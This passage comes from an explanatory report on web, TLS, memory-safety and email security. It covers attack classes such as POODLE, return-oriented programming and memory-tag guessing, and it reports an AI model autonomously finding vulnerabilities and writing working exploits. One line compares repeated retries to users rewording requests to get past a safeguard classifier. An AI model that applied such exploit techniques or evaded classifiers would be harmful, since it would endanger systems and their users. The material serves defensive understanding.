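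*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30–45% of Chrome page loads used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the operating system, and that 95–99% did by around 2020. Free certificates, warnings and HSTS all spread during the same years, so these numbers cannot show how much each contributed.

HTTPS adoption largely stopped growing after 2020. Most of the remaining HTTP use came from private sites, such as a home router's settings page. Many routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner to whom an authority could issue a certificate. Leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. Some of the remaining public sites used HTTP only to redirect visitors to HTTPS. Their owners could have changed this fairly easily but had never given it attention.

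Even a little remaining HTTP traffic helps attackers, who need only one insecure page load to send a user somewhere harmful. Google therefore announced in October 2025 that Chrome 154, due a year later, would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Chrome 154 began reaching desktop users on 22 September 2026, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). On 21 October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the warning was on by default for all users. They explained that the old "Not Secure" label appeared only after the browser had exposed the user's data, and never during a quick redirect.

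The same warning would not have worked in 2015, when more than half of page loads used plain HTTP. People would have seen it constantly and learned to click through it, as Sheffer and colleagues say users had already done with certificate warnings. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in 2026 nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Once a user approves a site, Chrome does not repeat the warning unless the user goes at least two weeks without visiting that site.

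Plain HTTP is still available. Users can approve a site or switch the warnings off, and private sites are exempt by default. But an attacker can no longer use the fallback on a new public site without the user first seeing a warning. Google could make this change because it controls a browser used by a large share of people on the web, while no company has similar control over the world's mail servers.

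A company that runs a language model on its own servers has even more control, since it can withdraw an old version from every user at once. Releasing a safer version of an open-weight model leaves the earlier one in use, much as a new mail standard leaves old servers running.

### Repairing TLS one attack at a time

A connection that uses TLS can still fall back to weaker protection. The two computers start by agreeing on a version of TLS and a set of encryption methods, and for years both were likely to accept old, weak choices. Sheffer and colleagues listed the known attacks in 2015, by which time researchers had found serious attacks on both of the most widely used encryption methods. The table lists some of the main attacks, the repair for older versions of TLS, and what the designers of TLS 1.3 later did about each.

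| Attack | Weakness | Repair in older versions | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher (1998) | A server's reactions to malformed messages help an attacker recover a session's key | Hide the differences between reactions | Removed this way of exchanging keys |
| Renegotiation (2009) | An attacker can attach their own data to the start of a victim's session | Link each new negotiation to the previous one | Removed renegotiation |
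| BEAST (2011) | TLS 1.0 encrypts data blocks from a predictable starting value | Use unpredictable values | Removed this type of encryption |
| CRIME (2012) | The size of compressed data gives away its contents | Turn off compression | Removed compression |
| RC4 biases (2013) | The RC4 cipher's output is not random enough | Stop using RC4 | Removed RC4 |
| Lucky Thirteen (2013) | The time a server takes to check a message gives clues to its contents | Use a different type of encryption | Removed the vulnerable type |

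Some repairs left openings or created new ones. TLS 1.0 stopped Bleichenbacher's attack from working through error messages, but the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records that the change opened a timing leak, which the designers did not address until TLS 1.2. The *triple handshake* attack of 2014 got around the repair for renegotiation. When BEAST appeared, many experts advised switching to RC4, which BEAST could not affect. By 2015, published attacks on RC4 needed about 67 million sessions, and Sheffer and colleagues considered them close to practical.

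The POODLE attack, which Google researchers published in 2014, shows most directly how supporting an old version can undermine the security of a new one. It targeted SSL 3.0, a version from 1996 that almost nobody still needed. Browsers still supported it because some badly written servers failed when a browser offered a newer version. If a connection failed, the browser retried with an older version. An attacker could therefore block each attempt until the browser offered SSL 3.0, even if the browser and server both supported TLS 1.2.

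The attacker could then use a weakness in how SSL 3.0 fills the last block of a message. The sender adds *padding*, meaningless bytes that complete the block, and the receiver checks only the last of them. The attacker used a script on a web page to make the victim's browser send the same secret cookie repeatedly, and each time copied an encrypted piece of it over the padding. The server accepted about one in 256 of the altered messages, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the cookie. A stolen login cookie lets an attacker into the victim's account.

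Sheffer and colleagues knew of no mitigation for POODLE within SSL 3.0. As a partial remedy, engineers added a signal that a browser sends when it retries a connection with an older version. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection. This protects a connection only if both the browser and the server support the signal, and the lasting solution was to stop supporting SSL 3.0.

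### Removing the weak options in TLS 1.3

Sheffer and colleagues had concluded that the root causes of these attacks needed "a more systematic solution". TLS 1.3, which the internet's standards body published in August 2018, went beyond new advice on settings and removed compression, renegotiation, the old key exchange and the vulnerable types of encryption from the protocol. This is class elimination for connections that use the new version. A server operator cannot enable RC4 in TLS 1.3 by mistake, because the protocol has no way to select it.

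Removing the old features caused problems for people who relied on them. With the old key exchange, anyone who held a server's private key could decrypt recorded traffic. Some banks used this to monitor their own networks and asked the designers to keep it. The designers refused because anyone who stole the key could also decrypt years of past traffic.

They also moved the analysis earlier. Researchers had mostly studied previous versions after people were already using them. For TLS 1.3, several groups built mathematical models of the drafts to search for attacks or prove that none existed. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated tool called Tamarin to find that an attacker could impersonate a user by combining two features, one that resumes an earlier session and one that identifies the user partway through a connection. The designers corrected the draft before anyone depended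 on it.

Such proofs cover only what the model includes. In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack on TLS 1.3 that makes a computer connect to itself while treating the connection as one with its partner. The attack requires two computers that share a key in advance and can each act as client or server, a case the earlier proofs had left out. A proof about the protocol also doesn't cover mistakes in the programs that implement it. Heartbleed, a fault that affected a large part of the internet in 2014, came from a missing length check in one TLS program, much like the buffer overflow described earlier.

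The designers disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2 so that it would work on existing networks. Some of the firewalls and other equipment that companies and network operators use to inspect traffic blocked connections that did not look like earlier versions of TLS. In trials, early drafts of TLS 1.3 failed too often for browser makers to release them. In the disguised version, the opening message gives its version as 1.2 and lists 1.3 only in an added field that older equipment ignores. Both sides also imitate the resumption of an earlier TLS 1.2 session, and they can send a message that had a function in TLS 1.2 but has none in 1.3.

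So the new version had to work around equipment that neither the user nor the website controlled. It also had to coexist with TLS 1.2, which many servers still needed. To prevent another POODLE, a server that supports 1.3 but receives a request for 1.2 places a fixed marker in the random number it sends back. If a browser that supports 1.3 receives the marker, it ends the connection, because the marker means that someone has interfered. The server usually signs the number, so the attacker can't remove the marker unnoticed, but connections that use the old key exchange have no such signature. The designers removed this weak option from TLS 1.3, but it can still undermine the defence against downgrades if both computers accept it in TLS 1.2.

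Developers have therefore continued to retire old options since 2018. The major browser makers dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020, more than 20 years after TLS 1.0 appeared. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets a deadline for a type of key that some certificate authorities use to sign certificates. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning for any site whose certificate depends on such a key, so the site's owner will have to get a new certificate or lose visitors.

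## Is it enough to make attacks harder? The case of memory errors in C

Browser makers could discourage plain HTTP because websites could move to HTTPS. Nobody can retire C in the same way, because operating systems, browsers and many devices depend on so much of it. Engineers have instead spent decades adding mitigations. Microsoft's red team considers the buffer overflow largely contained as a result, but Williams-King and colleagues do not. Which view is right depends on how much harder each mitigation makes an attack and whether that difficulty lasts.

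### How an overflow takes control

When a program calls a function, it sets aside memory for the function's variables in an area called the *stack*. It stores the *return address* nearby. This is the place in the code where the program should continue once the function finishes. An attacker can take control of the program by using an overlong input, like the 200-character name described earlier, to overwrite this address.

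*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from FreeBSD, a free operating system. Its file-sharing server copied part of each incoming message into a 128-byte space, starting 32 bytes in, which left room for 96 bytes. The code checked the length of the data but allowed up to 400 bytes. An attacker could therefore write 304 bytes past the end and take complete control of the server from anywhere on the internet. The fault went unnoticed for 17 years, until Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working attack without human help.

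### What each defence stops and what it leaves

A *stack canary* is a secret number that the compiler places between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow that runs along the stack to the return address has to overwrite the canary first. The program checks the number before the function returns, and shuts down if it has changed. Canaries do not protect memory outside the stack, so attackers turned to other areas of memory. They also turned to faults that leak secrets, because an attacker who can read the canary can write it back unchanged. Compilers also omit canaries from many functions to save time. FreeBSD's developers had used a setting that adds them only to functions with arrays of characters. The vulnerable function stored its data in an array of integers, so it had no canary.

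*Non-executable memory*, which Multics already had, keeps injected instructions from running, so attackers began reusing the program's own instructions. In *return-oriented programming*, they fill the stack with addresses, each pointing to a short fragment of existing code that ends with a return. Each return starts the next fragment, and together the fragments do what the attacker wants. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD chained 20 such fragments.

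To build such a chain, an attacker must know where the fragments are. *Address randomisation* loads code and data at unpredictable places, so an attacker who guesses will usually crash the program. FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel, the core of the operating system, so the model did not have to guess. On systems that do randomise, attackers look for a second fault that reveals an address. A large block of code usually moves as a unit, so an attacker can work out the rest from one leaked address. Researchers then tried shuffling code in smaller pieces. According to *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, it took over a decade to show that no randomisation of code alone could stop attackers from reusing it.

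*Control-flow integrity* makes a program check, before it jumps to a stored address, that the address is a legitimate destination, such as the start of a function. Many systems add a *shadow stack*, a protected second copy of the return addresses. These checks rule out most chains of fragments. Attackers then began reusing whole functions, or changing data without altering any jump addresses. For example, if a variable records whether the user is an administrator, changing it may be all an attacker needs to do.

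This history fits a 2013 survey by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, which concluded from real attacks that every protection then in use could be defeated. To find a pattern in the failures, Jacobs and colleagues drew a graph of the steps from a faulty pointer (a stored memory address) to an attacker's final goal, marked the steps that each of 40 defences blocks, and had a program search for remaining routes. Defences that act late, once the attacker can already read or write memory, often left a route open. Defences that stop the program from using a faulty pointer did much better, although few cover every kind of memory error.

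Defences added late also depend on one another. Control-flow integrity assumes that an attacker cannot rewrite the program's code. Many graphics processors, which now run most machine-learning work, do not prevent this, so an attacker can replace the code without making any jump that control-flow integrity would block.

### Memory tagging and the one-in-sixteen chance

*Memory tagging* acts earlier, when a program uses a faulty pointer. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), the version built into some ARM processors. The hardware attaches a tag with one of 16 values to every 16 bytes of memory. When a program requests memory, its *allocator*, the software that assigns memory, tags the block and puts a matching tag in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags at each access and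 stops the program if they differ.

An overflow into a neighbouring block usually reaches memory with a different tag. A *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, usually does too, because the allocator retags the memory before reusing it. With random tags, though, a wrong access has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the tag and passing the check.

The allocator can guarantee protection between neighbouring blocks by always giving them different tags. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) cites a Microsoft analysis in which this kind of guaranteed protection covered about 13% of the memory errors reported in the company's software. For many other errors, protection depends on chance, and the attacker's chance of success rises quickly with repeated tries. If the tags change after each crash, the chance that at least one of *n* tries passes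 is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ. If the tags stay the same and the attacker can choose which tag to try, each crash rules out one value.

| Number of tries | Chance of success if tags change after each crash | Chance of success if tags stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 28% | 31% |
| 11 | 51% | 69% |
| 16 | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 96% | 100% |

Unchanging tags are a practical concern because some servers have a master process that replaces each crashed worker with a fresh copy of itself. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) explains how an attacker can use these crashes to work out a tag. Longer tags would catch more wrong accesses, but they take up more memory. *Memory Tagging and how it improves C/C++ memory safety* (2018) calculates that 8-bit tags, which have 256 values, would catch 99.6% of wrong accesses. Even if the tags were chosen afresh for each try, an attacker who made fifty tries would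 still have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

The benefit of tagging therefore depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. The same is true of a safeguard classifier when a user keeps rewording a request to get past it. If a server restarts unattended, a failed attempt may do the attacker almost no harm. Noh and colleagues argue that a company that sells spyware has much more to lose. Its best exploits cost millions of dollars, which it recovers by using them against many people. If it attacked 16 tagged phones with an exploit that needed one lucky match, it could expect one success and 15 crashes. Any of those crashes could alert the victim, and the crash report could help the phone's maker find the fault.

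An attacker who learns the tag does not have to guess it. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, then discarding unneeded results. The discarded work cannot crash the program, but it can leave measurable traces that reveal a tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which introduces its own tagging system, cites research that used such leaks on Google's Pixel phones to bypass MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

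### Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple considered ARM's original design, MTE, too weak as a defence against attackers. It worked with ARM on an improved version and in 2025 released Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. MIE always checks the tag before an access goes through, whereas MTE also has a faster mode that reports a mismatch afterwards, which gives an attacker a short time to act. Apple designed its processors so that tag values cannot influence the instructions they run ahead of time. Its allocators also keep different types of data apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to put useful data where a faulty pointer will reach it.

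Checking every access first can slow programs considerably. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8, Noh and colleagues found that it slowed a set of standard tests by 56% on average and made one test more than six times slower. Their preliminary results for Apple's M5 chip, on a newer set of tests, show an average slowdown of 2%, though one further test took 29% longer. The difference affects who gets protection. Google offered MTE to people who joined its programme for high-risk users, while Apple turned MIE on by default for the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

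Apple had its own attack team test the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that real attackers had used against earlier systems, and could not get any of them to work even after substituting new faults. Allowing new faults made this a harder test than replaying old attacks, but the testers worked for Apple. Apple acknowledges that the design does not block some faults, such as an overflow that stays inside one block of memory and so never reaches memory with a different tag.

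In spring 2026 Calif, a small security company, announced the first public exploit to corrupt a Mac's kernel memory despite MIE. The exploit combines two faults, changes only data, and gives an ordinary user full control of the computer. One of Calif's researchers found the faults on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Mythos Preview helped find the faults and build the exploit, but human experts contributed most to getting past MIE.

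The attack is narrower than the spyware Apple mainly had in mind, because the attacker must already be able to run a program on the Mac. Calif also withheld the details until Apple could issue a fix, so its announcement does not show whether the method would work with other faults. The speed is still a bad sign for a defence that took five years to build and was meant to make exploits slow and expensive to develop.

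Mitigations have nevertheless changed who can attack a phone. Apple says the only system-level attacks on iPhones it sees in the wild come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. Microsoft's description of memory errors as largely contained is therefore reasonable for most iPhone owners, but the arms race described by Williams-King and colleagues is closer to the truth for someone a government has targeted.

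### Android's move to Rust

Google took a different approach with Android. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, and changed most of the old C and C++ only to fix bugs. One of these languages was Rust, which gives programmers the low-level control of C, but its compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. In September 2024 Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory errors fell too, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the drop in their share was not simply due to an increase in other kinds of fault.

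Protecting only new code helped a lot even though most of Android's code was still unsafe. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, and the chance of someone finding it stays constant, a fraction e^(−t/λ) remains after t years. Google used an average of 2.5 years in a simulation, which would leave five-year-old code with e⁻², or about 14%, of its original vulnerabilities.

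Suppose programmers add 100 memory errors a year, and each error lasts 2.5 years on average. The total levels off at about 250, because at that point people fix errors as fast as programmers add them. If programmers then write all new code in a language that prevents such errors, only about 34 of the 250 will remain five years later, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Android's change was more gradual, and Google was also improving the safety of its old code, so the decline was not all due to Rust.

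Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly, estimating 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust in Android and about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines, which developers caught before public release. But if the true rate were as high as 1.1 per million lines, there would be only about a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in that much code, and even that rate is some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

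A bigger problem is that the two figures may not be comparable. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it, while the figure for C and C++ draws on a longer history. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, since Google finds that vulnerabilities tend to turn up early in the life of code. *Unsafe* blocks, where Rust lets programmers do things the compiler cannot verify, provide a further check. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the same rate as C, they alone would contain about 200.

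The one fault that turned up was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a program for reading images. Android's hardened allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with pages that no program may access, so the overflow would have caused a crash rather than given an attacker something to exploit. The mitigation would thus have protected against an error that the safer language had not prevented. Not all Android devices have this protection, because Google does not yet require every manufacturer to use Scudo.

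Other gaps appear where safe and unsafe code meet. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. The error was in one of the unsafe operations that such a program must use to control hardware, and the model could not turn it into a working exploit.

Adding Rust to an old C program can even allow attacks that mitigations had blocked. An attacker may use a fault in the C code to change an address that the Rust code later follows without checking, because Rust normally guarantees that addresses are valid. Jacobs and colleagues identified 55 minimal combinations of defences that blocked every attack in their model of C code. Only four still blocked every attack when the C code shared memory with Rust. All four prevented faulty pointers from arising, whereas many of the others caught them only when the program tried to use them.

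Rust has also been easier to keep using than many mitigations, which slow programs down or add work for developers. Android's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

### Does patching old code run out of faults?

Google's explanation assumes that old code becomes safer as people patch it. Schell doubted this in the 1970s, when each new tiger team found new holes. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) analysed vulnerability records and could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they do, patching hardly reduces the number of flaws left for attackers.

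Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested the idea in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline.

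The decline was slow. Of the original flaws that people eventually reported, half went unreported for at least 2.6 years, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end of the study. The simple exponential curve in Google's explanation did not fit the data. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* later extended the study to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. It also found that OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

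Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched or how skilled they were, so fewer reports might mean fewer flaws, or only that the remaining ones were too difficult for those people to find. One flaw that nobody reported during either study came from Niels Provos, who added a feature to OpenBSD's networking code in November 1998. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recounts that his code contained a fault that let an attacker crash the machine, and that it stayed there for 27 years. The crash required one number to be both below one limit and above a higher one. This was possible because the code compared numbers by subtracting them, and a sufficiently distant value made both comparisons come out true.

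Mythos Preview found the fault during about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. One old fault is consistent with the downward trend, since Ozment and Schechter expected many to remain. But it shows that the trend measured how many flaws people could find with the methods they had. A new method can uncover flaws that earlier searchers would have taken decades to find, if they found them at all.

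By 7 April 2026 Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. By then the maintainers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, partly because the search had been running for only weeks and Anthropic had people check each report before sending it. Human checking and repair had sped up much less than discovery, so they now limited how quickly software became safer.

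Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They compare language models with *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now routinely use them to find faults before attackers do. A commenter on LWN's *Significant raise of reports* (2026) similarly suggested that the surge in Linux bug reports may be clearing a long backlog, if people are reporting bugs faster than programmers write new ones. Another commenter said this depends on developers applying the same scrutiny to new code before accepting it.

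Even if the backlog shrinks, people who have not installed the patches remain exposed, and a published patch shows attackers where the fault was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel and asked which it could probably exploit. The model chose 40 and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Provos argues that defenders cannot win by patching faster, because anyone can now search for more faults by paying for more computing, but organisations still take time to test and install each fix. He reproduced the discovery of his own fault with several models, including an open-weight one, and concludes that defenders should assume attackers have the same ability.

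### Friction and hard barriers

Some mitigations make an attack tedious without making it impossible. Carlini and colleagues expect these defences, which depend on "friction rather than hard barriers", to become considerably weaker against attackers who use language models, because the models can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers.

Results with Firefox support this. Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of known faults in the browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The defences were also the same, so the difference came from the attacker's ability to get through the remaining steps.

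Linux gave a more mixed result. Mythos Preview found a number of kernel faults that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them even after several thousand scans, and Anthropic credits the kernel's layered defences. But when it started as an ordinary user on the machine, it combined two, three or four faults to gain full control in nearly a dozen cases. Layered defences that only make attacks harder can therefore still stop an attacker who starts with little access.

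It is also hard to say which defences are barriers. Carlini and colleagues count address randomisation and non-executable memory as barriers, yet in one of their own Linux exploits the model used an extra bug to locate the kernel in memory. Randomisation is a barrier only while no such leak exists. Non-executable memory reliably stops an attacker from running injected code, but return-oriented programming makes injected code unnecessary. Memory tagging is a barrier to an overflow into a neighbouring block with a different tag, but it only adds friction for many other errors.

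One response to Mythos Preview, TrustedSec's *mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, defends the record of friction by pointing out that successive mitigations in Windows made exploits harder, less reliable and more expensive. Attackers then shifted to other forms of abuse, so break-ins may not fall as much as memory exploits do.

Davis (2026) argues for stronger hardware in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*. CHERI is a processor design in which each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may reach, so stopping an overflow does not depend on chance. Davis was writing for an alliance that promotes CHERI, and he thought it unclear whether AI had yet radically changed how people discover bugs.

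Provos would put less effort into individual faults and more into rules that limit what an attacker can do after exploiting any of them. For example, a company can block its servers from making outgoing connections, so that an intruder cannot download more tools. It can also allow computers to run only approved programs. By his own analysis of public breach reports, these two rules and hardware login keys would have impeded about 65% of the incidents. His approach resembles David C's advice to assume that a model will be tricked and to restrict its tools.

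Provos includes memory tagging among his rules even though in many cases it catches errors by chance. One reason is that it can spread quickly, because people get the new hardware when they replace their phones every few years. Rewriting the world's C and C++ in safer languages will take much longer.

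## What if everyone must adopt the fix? The case of email authentication

Apple could turn on memory tagging for every new iPhone because it designs both the processor and the operating system. No single company has that control over email, because companies, universities and individuals run their own mail servers. A check on who sent a message works only if the sender's side and the receiver's side both take part.

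Email needs such a check because SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, does not verify either of a message's two sender addresses. The sending server gives the *envelope address* during delivery, and other servers use it to return mail they cannot deliver. The *From line* is part of the message itself and is the address the reader sees. A fraudster can write a bank's address in both, which engineers call *spoofing*.

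Engineers later added three checks to email, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where the owner of a domain such as example.com can publish short text records.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

*Sender Policy Framework* (SPF) lets a domain publish a list of the servers permitted to send its mail. Suppose Alice writes from alice@example.com, and her company sends all its mail from one server. The company publishes the record `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`, which lists that server's address. The `-all` means that mail from any other server should fail the check. The receiving server reads the domain in the envelope address, fetches that domain's record and checks whether it lists the connecting server's address.

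*From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPF does not check the From line. A fraudster can therefore put their own domain, with a valid SPF record, on the envelope and still show the reader Alice's address.

*DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM) adds a signature to each message. Alice's server uses a private key to sign the text and some of the headers, including the From line, and names the domain that is signing. The receiver fetches the matching public key from DNS and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed parts. But the fraudster can sign with their own domain, or not sign at all. A receiver who gets an unsigned message can't tell whether it is a forgery or comes from an honest sender who doesn't use DKIM. The attack on STARTTLS exploits the same ambiguity.

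*DMARC* ties the other two checks to the address the reader sees. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, says that a message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. A subdomain of the same organisation usually counts as a match, so news.example.com matches example.com. The fraudster's own SPF record and signature no longer produce a pass, because they belong to a different domain.

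The owner's DMARC record also states a policy for messages that fail:

- `p=none` expresses no preference.
- `p=quarantine` marks them as suspicious, which usually means the spam folder.
- `p=reject` asks the receiver to refuse them.

The owner can also ask for regular reports on mail that uses the domain, but receivers are free to ignore both requests. According to Deccio and colleagues (2021), the system works only if the owner publishes the records, the sending server signs the mail, and the receiving server checks it. If receivers don't check, a spoofed email can still reach someone's inbox.

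### One message by three routes

Suppose Alice's company uses all three checks with `p=reject`, and she sends Bob the same message three ways. One copy goes straight to his mailbox. Another goes to his old university address, which forwards to that mailbox. The third goes to a gardening mailing list that Bob subscribes to, which adds a footer to every message.

| Route | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
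| Direct | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Through the university's forwarder | Fails, because the university's server is not on example.com's list | Passes, because the message is unchanged | Passes on DKIM alone |
| Through the mailing list | Passes for the list's domain, which doesn't match the From line | Fails, because the footer changed the message | Fails |

The forwarder's result assumes that the forwarder doesn't change the message or its envelope address. Many forwarders alter headers or text, and then DKIM fails as well. The list's result assumes that the list puts its own address on the envelope, as lists commonly do to collect returned mail. If the list kept Alice's address, SPF would fail outright.

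The copy from the list looks like a forgery to Bob's provider. If the provider follows the policy that Alice's company chose, it refuses the message. List software often treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address no longer works, so the list may unsubscribe Bob, who did nothing wrong.

Martin, Lear and colleagues described these problems in 2016 in *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. Herr and Levine now tell domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish `p=reject`, and tell receivers never to reject a message because of that policy alone. They concede that few receivers are this careful and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

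List operators solved the problem themselves by rewriting the From line. For example, bob@example.com might become bob=example.com@user.somelist.example, an address in the list's own domain that passes DMARC. Readers then see the list's domain instead of the author's. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal", but all mailing list software has adopted them.

### ARC and the trouble with vouching

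Engineers designed the *Authenticated Received Chain* (ARC) so that an intermediary could vouch for a message it had altered. In the gardening example, ARC would work like this:

1. The list's server checks Alice's message when it arrives and finds that it passes DMARC.
2. The server adds the footer, records the earlier result in a new header, and signs both the record and the altered message.
3. Bob's provider sees that DMARC now fails. It also finds the list's valid signature on a statement that the message passed earlier, so it can choose to accept it.

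The cryptography worked, but as *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) puts it, "Signatures Are Not Trust". A fraudster can also run a server, write that a forged message from Alice passed every check, and sign that false statement correctly. Bob's provider therefore has to know whether the signer is honest.

ARC needed a reputation system covering potentially thousands of forwarders and mailing lists, and nobody built one for the whole internet. Early users kept lists of intermediaries they trusted, which helped between partners but did not scale. ARC also had no way to record what an intermediary had changed, so a receiver could not tell a harmless footer from a new link to a fraudulent site. It was most useful inside single organisations, where one operator controlled all the servers.

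In an April 2026 working draft, Adams and Levine propose that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets these standards, retire ARC and discourage new deployments. They want ARC's useful parts to go into DKIM2, a planned successor to DKIM. The draft is not an IETF decision and was set to expire on 24 October.

*DKIM2 Motivation* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) proposes instead that each intermediary, such as a mailing list, record how to undo its changes. Bob's provider could then remove the footer and check Alice's server's signature against her original message. It would no longer have to rely on the list to know who wrote the message, but it would still have to judge what the list had added.

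DKIM2 also deals with *replay*. An ordinary DKIM signature does not cover the envelope's sender and recipient, so a spammer can obtain one signed message from a respected provider and resend it to a million people with the signature intact. In DKIM2 each server signs those addresses too. The IETF draft *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026) calls this a genuine improvement but raises doubts about the instructions for undoing changes to a message's text.

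The main specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), reached revision 09 on 1 November 2026 and is still a draft. The full guarantee that Gondwana and colleagues describe holds only if everyone who handles a message takes part, so DKIM2 will face the same adoption problem as the checks it is meant to repair.

### Most of the growth has been in records, not enforcement

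In January 2017, 3.1% of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record and 0.4% had a policy of rejecting mail that failed the check, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). By comparison, 47.7% published an SPF record. Four years later, *The Evolution of DNS based Email Authentication* (2021) put DMARC adoption at about 11%. Growth then accelerated. The *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) by EasyDMARC, which sells DMARC services, found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026.

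Less popular domains lag behind. Another vendor's survey, DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026), found DMARC on 30.4% of 5.5 million domains. Counting all the DMARC records in DNS is a poor measure of adoption, because one operator can create huge numbers of them at once. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* describes surges of up to millions of records, most of which often disappeared within a few quarters.

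A domain can publish a DMARC record without asking receivers to act on failing mail. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found 458,467 DMARC records among the top million domains in July 2026. Only 46.9% of the domains with records asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, down 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. The most common record, on 58,064 domains, was `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, and another 32,682 domains had the same text without the last semicolon. These domains, about a fifth of those with records, neither ask receivers to act nor give an address for reports.

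The estimate varies with the sample and the definition. An Internet Society study of 99,300 domains in 2026 found that 64% of those with DMARC had a policy of quarantine or rejection. Länge and colleagues scanned the top 100,000 domains daily from April to December 2025, and their figure was about 49% at the start. Under their stricter test, a domain did not count as protected if its policy was to reject for its own name but exempted its subdomains. Such an exemption lets a fraudster invent an address at a subdomain such as support.example.com.

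Owners are supposed to start with `p=none` and use the reports to find legitimate mail that fails, such as invoices sent by an outside billing firm, before they ask anyone to block failing mail. The UK's NCSC, quoted by DMARCguard, says most organisations report being able to move on from `p=none` after about six to eight weeks. In the daily scans, 19,625 domains were collecting reports without an effective policy in April 2025, and only about 11% of them had moved to quarantine or rejection, with reports still on, by December. About 89% of all domains in the sample never changed category.

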